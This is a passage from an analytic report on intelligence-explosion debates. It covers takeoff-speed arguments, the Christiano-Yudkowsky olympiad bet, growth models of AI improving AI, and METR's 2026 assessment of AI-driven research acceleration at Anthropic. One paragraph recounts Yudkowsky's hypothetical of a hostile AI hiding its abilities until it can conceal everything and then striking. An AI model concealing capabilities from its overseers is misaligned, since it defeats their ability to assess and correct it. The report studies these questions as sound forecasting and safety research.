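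Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would speed up. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists left far more room for rivals. He thought these rivals fared better mainly because information leaked, which let them copy what worked. He therefore expected the next growth mode to spread through the world economy too, and did not expect one basement project to leave everyone else behind.

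Yudkowsky accepted most of Hanson's list of factors that decide how far a winner gets ahead, and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. That is a fair reply to the Engelbart example, because Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but left the thinking to them, so the feedback was weak. It doesn't address the point about leaks, since an AI that improved itself quickly could still have rivals close behind if their owners had copied the same ideas. On the other hand, Hanson was generalizing from only two transitions between growth modes, with rough numbers for both.

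### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff, mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AI first, and thought it would already be useful enough to transform the economy. He also proposed a test based on world output, which in a slow takeoff would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

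The last two thousand years give him some support. In Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the successive doublings of world output since the year 0 take roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. No doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before it. If that limit held, a one-year doubling would follow one that took at most three years, and the takeoff would be slow. However, doublings have become longer since 1975, so the pattern had broken. AI Impacts' search also found sharper changes in prehistory.

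Whether a takeoff passes the test depends on how fast AI's share of the economy grows. One reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can do any work that people do, and that AI output triples every year. The table compares this with a case in which AI output grows tenfold every year. Human output stays at 100 in both cases.

| World output | AI triples yearly | AI grows tenfold yearly |
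|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling begins | 101 | 100 |
| When it begins | 200 | 112.5 |
| One year later | 400 | 225 |

In the first case, output very nearly doubles in the preceding four years, and a little ordinary growth would complete the doubling, so the takeoff is slow. In the second case, output rises by only an eighth, so the takeoff is fast, although AI grew at a constant rate in both cases.

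The test also somewhat favors the gradual side. Three ordinary years of 3 percent growth followed by one year of 83 percent would count as a four-year doubling, even though few people would call the growth in that fourth year slow.

Yudkowsky thought world output was the wrong thing to watch. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicted that it would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation would keep powerful but imperfect AI out of the economy. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would change little while approval takes so long. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities. It would wait while it could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing and strike once it could conceal everything, so a small gain in ability could produce a huge change in behavior.

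Christiano reasonably asked Yudkowsky to name another measure if he disliked output, and said he would predict gradual change in that too. But Alexander shows why the choice of measure matters so much with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

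In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a prediction they disagreed about that could be tested before the end of the world. This was surprisingly hard, because both expected fairly steady progress for some time. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect many ordinary programmers to earn that much either, nor did he expect a training run that expensive until people had already faced the main dangers of AI.

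Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what new AI results implied. When a program called EfficientZero reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, Yudkowsky said in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had seen a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favor.

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, as the subject of their bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8 percent, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem below 4 percent. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal above 16 percent.

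In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and according to a comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was that year's hardest by the rule Christiano had set.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favors Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but that he would move less if the AI failed on the hardest problems, which it did.

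The result is modest evidence. Both men thought the event unlikely, and one commenter believed that most deep learning researchers would have given it more than a 16 percent chance without sharing Yudkowsky's views on takeoff. Christiano also warned that the bet had little to do with whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in mathematical AI before. The result shows that a well-informed gradualist underestimated how fast one ability would improve, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when AI improves itself.

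### Which predictions have come due

The dates are the easiest predictions to check. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's early date of 2021 has also passed. Vinge's window ends in 2030. The missed dates don't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion, but they suggest that people who find it convincing tend to expect the event too soon.

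Investment in AI has matched Christiano's forecast better than Yudkowsky's. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano expected AI to attract hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars before superintelligence. Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical because he thought regulation would hold back profitable uses. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Hanson's record is mixed. He expected the first human-level AI to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. However, several companies have stayed within months of one another in AI development, which fits his belief that information leaks.

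The main disagreement is still open. World output grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling has begun. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth until the end and Christiano predicted it until a few years before the end, so ordinary growth today is little evidence for one view over the other. Vinge's scenario of a takeoff within hours is also untested, because no AI has reached the stage from which it would start.

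The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less likely the economy is to double over four years first, because companies need time to adopt new tools and build things with them. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should therefore lean toward expecting a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's test, even if every step in the technology is small.

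## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

When AI takes over the research that improves AI, better AI supplies more research effort, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Bostrom called these two effects optimization power and recalcitrance. Most of the recent attempts to measure them start from an equation that economists use for research in general.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

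dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, dA/dt is how fast that level rises, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. In models of AI, A usually means software efficiency. If a new method can train an equally good model with half the computing power, A has doubled.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two people working on the same problem may have the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52 percent faster, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by 24 percent every time A doubles.

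With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Jones suggested that technology has grown steadily anyway because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has kept growing too. AI could add researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and C is the computing power available to run it. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

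dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The new exponent on A is p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if p = 1 and slower than exponential if p < 1. If p > 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity on a definite date.

Many authors instead report the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Both p and r are above 1 when λ is larger than β and below 1 when it is smaller, but their values otherwise differ. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose results come up below, uses the letter r for the exponent called p here.

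Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The doubling gives the company twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 1.52. Harder problems multiply it by 0.76. The pace therefore rises by a factor of 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows the total time in months.

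| Doublings of A | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 10 | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| 15 | 81 | 180 | 565 |
| 20 | 87 | 240 | 1,210 |

In the first case, the doublings take no more than about 93 months in total, however many there are. In the last case, AI also keeps improving itself without human help, but the twentieth doubling alone takes about 14 years. A small error in either exponent can therefore turn one forecast into the other.

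All three cases hold computing power fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If so, once computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now just to keep overall progress at its present rate.

### Estimates of r

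Jones's equation can be used to estimate r from history. If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, estimates r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

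The count of papers is a poor measure of effort. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision, so counting papers on language misses some of the work behind these models. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress, not a year-by-year record. Computer chess has much better records, because ratings track the strength of programs over time. An earlier study of chess estimated r at 0.83.

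Ho and Whitfill tried a second method for language models, using figures from OpenAI. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. Weighting the two inputs by their share of the research budget gives an r of about 0.96.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used the first set of estimates to work out how fast an explosion might be. The group of 22 researchers includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Averaging over the three fields gave them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace. Nine doublings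 then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation is fragile because the speed depends on λ minus β, while r depends only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is the opposite of duplicated effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves call this unrealistic and explain that the data are not enough to estimate the separate exponents well. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 37 months instead of 17. Efficiency would also have to improve nearly a millionfold by then, compared with a few hundredfold in the original calculation, so physical limits are more likely to interfere.

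With the original values, the formula also gives infinite software efficiency about two months after the tenfold point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no real process could do this, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a limited speed.

However, the 17-month figure leaves out a possible jump at the start. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the true number could be ten times lower or higher. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. If AI became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, the research workforce would grow enormously before the first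 round of AI improving AI was complete.

### Generation time

The equations above assume that every small gain feeds back at once, but each gain has to go round the loop first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much this delay matters. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 meters away, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the room. A continuous equation describes the howl well because these steps are too short to notice, but the steps in AI research can last months.

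In Solomonoff's model of AIs that make computers faster, the generation time starts at two years and halves with each doubling of speed:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The rounds never take more than four years in total, so infinitely many fit into that time. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds happen by then, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

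Ord proves that capability has a singularity, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite time, if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other.

If the first round of improvement takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the times shrink very slightly faster, so that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, they add up to about 101 years. Capability then becomes infinite in year 101 even if the gains also shrink, with the first adding 1, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on. The roboticist Hans Moravec found a similar threshold in Solomonoff's model. It still produces a singularity if the tenth generation of machines is 100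 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, but not if they are only 10 and 100 times as fast.

Growth can still be much faster than exponential without a singularity. If capability starts at 2 and squares itself every year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has 309 digits, but it is finite in every year. Ord considers this kind of growth the normal case in models that include the length of the loop, because he thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero.

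Even continuous equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time, if progress is proportional to A multiplied by the logarithm of A. Kurzweil, who made the word "singularity" famous, preferred that form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly describes hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, and says that friction in real systems usually turns such growth into an S-shaped curve long before the singularity.

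A minimum generation time changes the later behavior of Solomonoff's model. If no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years, but after that speed doubles every month. Growth is then only exponential, though it multiplies speed by 4,096 every year. Ord expects progress in a real explosion to start at its human pace, accelerate as automation shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and level off as it approaches some limit. He also warns that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress every year.

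Ord's results imply that an explosion would be hard to recognize while it is happening. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the pattern could continue forever without a singularity. A few months of measurements cannot show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on the whole future of the curve. The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI's average time between mistakes became infinite, this would mean only that it was 100 percent reliable on one kind of task.

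For this reason Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay between research and deployment in its model. This delay is similar to the delayed neutrons that made Fermi's pile slow enough to control. The paper places the start of runaway improvement at a stability threshold, which need not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

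### Long training runs

The most obvious delay in AI research is training. A company's largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement required a new run of that length, the cycle of AI improving AI could repeat at most four times a year. Even if each cycle brought a tenfold gain, progress would be limited to a factor of 10,000 a year, and there would be no singularity.

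Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that the same gains in efficiency could make training runs and experiments shorter. This is true, but a company that uses a gain to shorten a round of development gets less improvement from that round. For example, if a new method needs half as much computing power, the company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

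Companies can also improve a model they have already trained by giving it further practice or better tools, and these loops are much shorter. Ord points out that a program can redesign the instructions and tools around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Developing a new way of making chips, by contrast, could take decades. An explosion would need short loops that keep producing large gains. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much training runs will slow progress.

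### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on a limited number of shared chips, so a million additional researchers might be waiting for chips most of the time. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research. After adjusting for factors such as stock awards and staff who do no research, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the cost of research.

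They use this share in a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas), in which more labor always helps, but each addition helps less if computing power stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research output by only 26 percent. The formula cuts every estimate of r to a third, so 1.9 becomes about 0.6 and 1.2 becomes 0.4. All the central estimates then fall below 1, which means the explosion dies out. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays slightly above 1.

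Other formulas cap the speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes one in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. That cap would rule out a singularity, but change could still be sudden, since a year's progress at today's pace would take only about 12 days while the effect lasted.

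The strength of this friction depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labor. If small experiments are enough, labor can replace computing power fairly well. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the best current models, labor and computing power are each of little use without the other. Better algorithms do not solve the problem in that case, because they reduce the computing power an experiment needs but also make the next frontier model larger.

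In reply, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. They add that automated researchers might get better at this, design more careful experiments, or look for improvements that need no experiments. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

History provides a further reason for doubt. One study that retrained older kinds of model attributed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to better algorithms. Changes that help much more at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of about 2,700, while improvements independent of scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. If companies had stopped adding chips in 2012, they would have seen little of the gain. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected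 to have them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had a reason to look for other methods.

### Data

Language models learn largely from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 this supply will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. Human experts can write more examples, but they may have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

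AI companies have partly escaped this limit by having models make their own training data. A model attempts many mathematical problems, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a dispute over how far this can go. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to discover much more efficient ways of learning, since human learning shows that they are possible. For example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than a self-driving car needs.

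Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that efficient learning does not help if the data do not exist. Much of what researchers and engineers know is not written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed thinks that collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI models, told the publication Transformer that a shortage of human experts already holds this work back.

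Both sides may be right about different kinds of work. An AI that tries to speed up a program can measure the result in minutes, whereas one that designs drugs has to wait for laboratory tests and clinical trials. A lack of data is therefore likely to slow AI that improves AI less than it slows AI in other fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the paper's condition for self-sustaining acceleration. AI research could therefore speed up sharply while the rest of the economy changed little.

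### Tasks that resist automation

The calculation of an explosion in 17 months assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they may slow down the rest. Davidson and three economists have shown that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Whether it will is an empirical question.

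In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would probably change little.

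Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Unlike in everyday usage, a better result on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency.

Neither making AI cheaper to run nor teaching it new tasks is enough by itself. If AI becomes cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another, AI that can do 90 percent of the tasks could raise research output to at most about 370 times what the human staff would produce alone, even with unlimited chips. If no task could make up for another, the limit would be ten times. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become cheaper to run, the company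 has to spread the same chips over more and more work. The number of AIs doing research is then fixed, and they cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find.

Each half of the model has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth in the work AI can do per unit of computing power by growth in research staff, and gets 1.07. The estimate for capability is less direct, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses the length of the software tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in the tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes a little under half of the trend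 to better software and the rest to more computing power, and gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the model leaves things out. It omits computing power for experiments, which may be the most important friction. It also always leaves some tasks to humans, so it cannot describe full automation.

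The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The low figure counts only gains that do not depend on scale, so the disputes over experiments and efficiency partly overlap.

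In Tadepalli's model, a government could prevent an explosion by limiting gains in efficiency, however capable AI became. At his central estimate of 1.07, lowering the returns by about 6 percent would be enough, but the true value could well be 0.5 or 2.5. The limit could also be hard to enforce, because work on efficiency consists largely of writing code.

### Spurts and thresholds

AI may not speed up all parts of research equally. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that sustains itself at first and then stops. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45 percent, while making it a thousand times as efficient reduces the total by only about 50 percent. Progress would be rapid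 at first, then stall until somebody improved the other process.

Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a far more intelligent AI could at most double that use. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easiest to check, which makes spurts quite likely. For a while, people inside a company might not be able to tell a spurt from the start of an explosion.

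Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the loop has to be. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent. A rough estimate of the actual increase per point since early 2025 is 9 percent. That estimate is probably too high, but the figure is rising.

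Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are approaching it. They conclude that there is a coherent route to an explosion through software alone and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. This is fair as a claim about what is possible, but the same evidence is also consistent with an r of 0.4 to 0.6 once the shortage of computing power is included. In that case, full automation would bring a burst of progress that then faded.

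Better data could narrow this range. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, or checking whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. One reader doubted that such experiments would be practical and instead proposed studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues propose starting with a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Only a few companies could run the most informative experiments, because testing a method at the scale of a frontier model takes enough computing power to train one.

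## Measured acceleration inside AI companies in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outside researchers examine its internal records for eleven weeks in 2026. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. This is the best evidence so far on whether AI is accelerating its own development. But Anthropic withheld most of the underlying data, and a year of faster progress is too short to show whether the pace is still rising.

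### METR's assessment

A team from METR, a Berkeley, California, nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither requested nor received access to those models.

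METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. When METR analyzed the data in other ways, for example by changing its assumption about how question difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these analyses fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise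 look larger than it is.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the old rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work.

A doubling of the rate of progress is modest compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' survey, because a year at 1.9 times the old rate brings only about eleven months of extra progress. The doubling matters mainly because of its possible cause.

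METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

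AI still mostly helped people with their work. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life."

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

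The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are nearly what one would need to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would be important if outsiders could see the reasons for it.

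METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized the redactions.

Anthropic had described the speed-up more cautiously in public than in private. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said that more than twofold was plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version.

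The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

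METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It says the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. The estimate is too uncertain to show exactly when a company's acceleration passed a factor of two.

### From faster coding to faster progress

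Anthropic has also published figures of its own. The table shows some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new production code written by Claude | a few percent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (spring 2026) |
| Speed-up Claude achieved in a program that trains a small model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |
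| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

Most of these numbers have large caveats, and Anthropic states the main ones itself. The eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code is not always better. The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. Still, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast.

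The last row needs the most care because it concerns the judgment Claude would need to direct research. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Claude could often improve on the researcher's decision. On another 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge, itself a Claude model, preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

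Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

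Employees' estimates vary widely. In March, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much (the median answer) with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. By October, staff who answered informal polls with emoji said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Some of the extra work is worth doing only because AI makes it quick. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it did not save four years of anyone's time.

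Faster staff would not speed up progress by the same factor, because the steps that have not sped up limit the whole process (Amdahl's law). Code review is already one such limit at Anthropic, where people now struggle to keep up with the code Claude writes.

Computing power for experiments is another limit. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, which gives labor a weight of one third, making staff 4 times as fast multiplies research output by about 1.6, and making them 12 times as fast multiplies it by about 2.3. Employees can therefore feel 12 times faster while their company progresses only about twice as fast. The numbers may match partly by luck, since METR treats the emoji polls as very loose evidence.

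METR's staff disagree about how to infer research productivity from the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold increase in code implies that each researcher at Anthropic gets more than twice as much done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues reject this conclusion.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to the March survey by asking Anthropic to say exactly what it thinks such answers measure, and suggested that an outside group do the interviews, as METR did later in the year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train." But Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated its speed-up, since it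 told the public the figure was below 2x while privately thinking it might be above 2x.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown reportedly said in September that getting AI to do AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. This suggests that OpenAI expects a large benefit, but it doesn't show how much faster its models are improving.

### One doubling or many

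A company that has made two years of progress in one year might have had a single lucky jump, moved to a permanently faster pace, or still be speeding up. The table shows a simple version of each path, measured in years of progress at the old rate. The single jump adds an extra year of progress in the first few months, while the rising pace doubles every year.

| Months since the change | One jump | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
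|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 36 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

METR's study ended about 12 months after the date at which it split the data, and at 12 months the three columns agree. They would differ somewhat after six more months, but an estimate with a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9 is too imprecise to reliably distinguish 3.0 from 3.7. Two or three years of data would be enough, but by then it might be too late to slow a real explosion.

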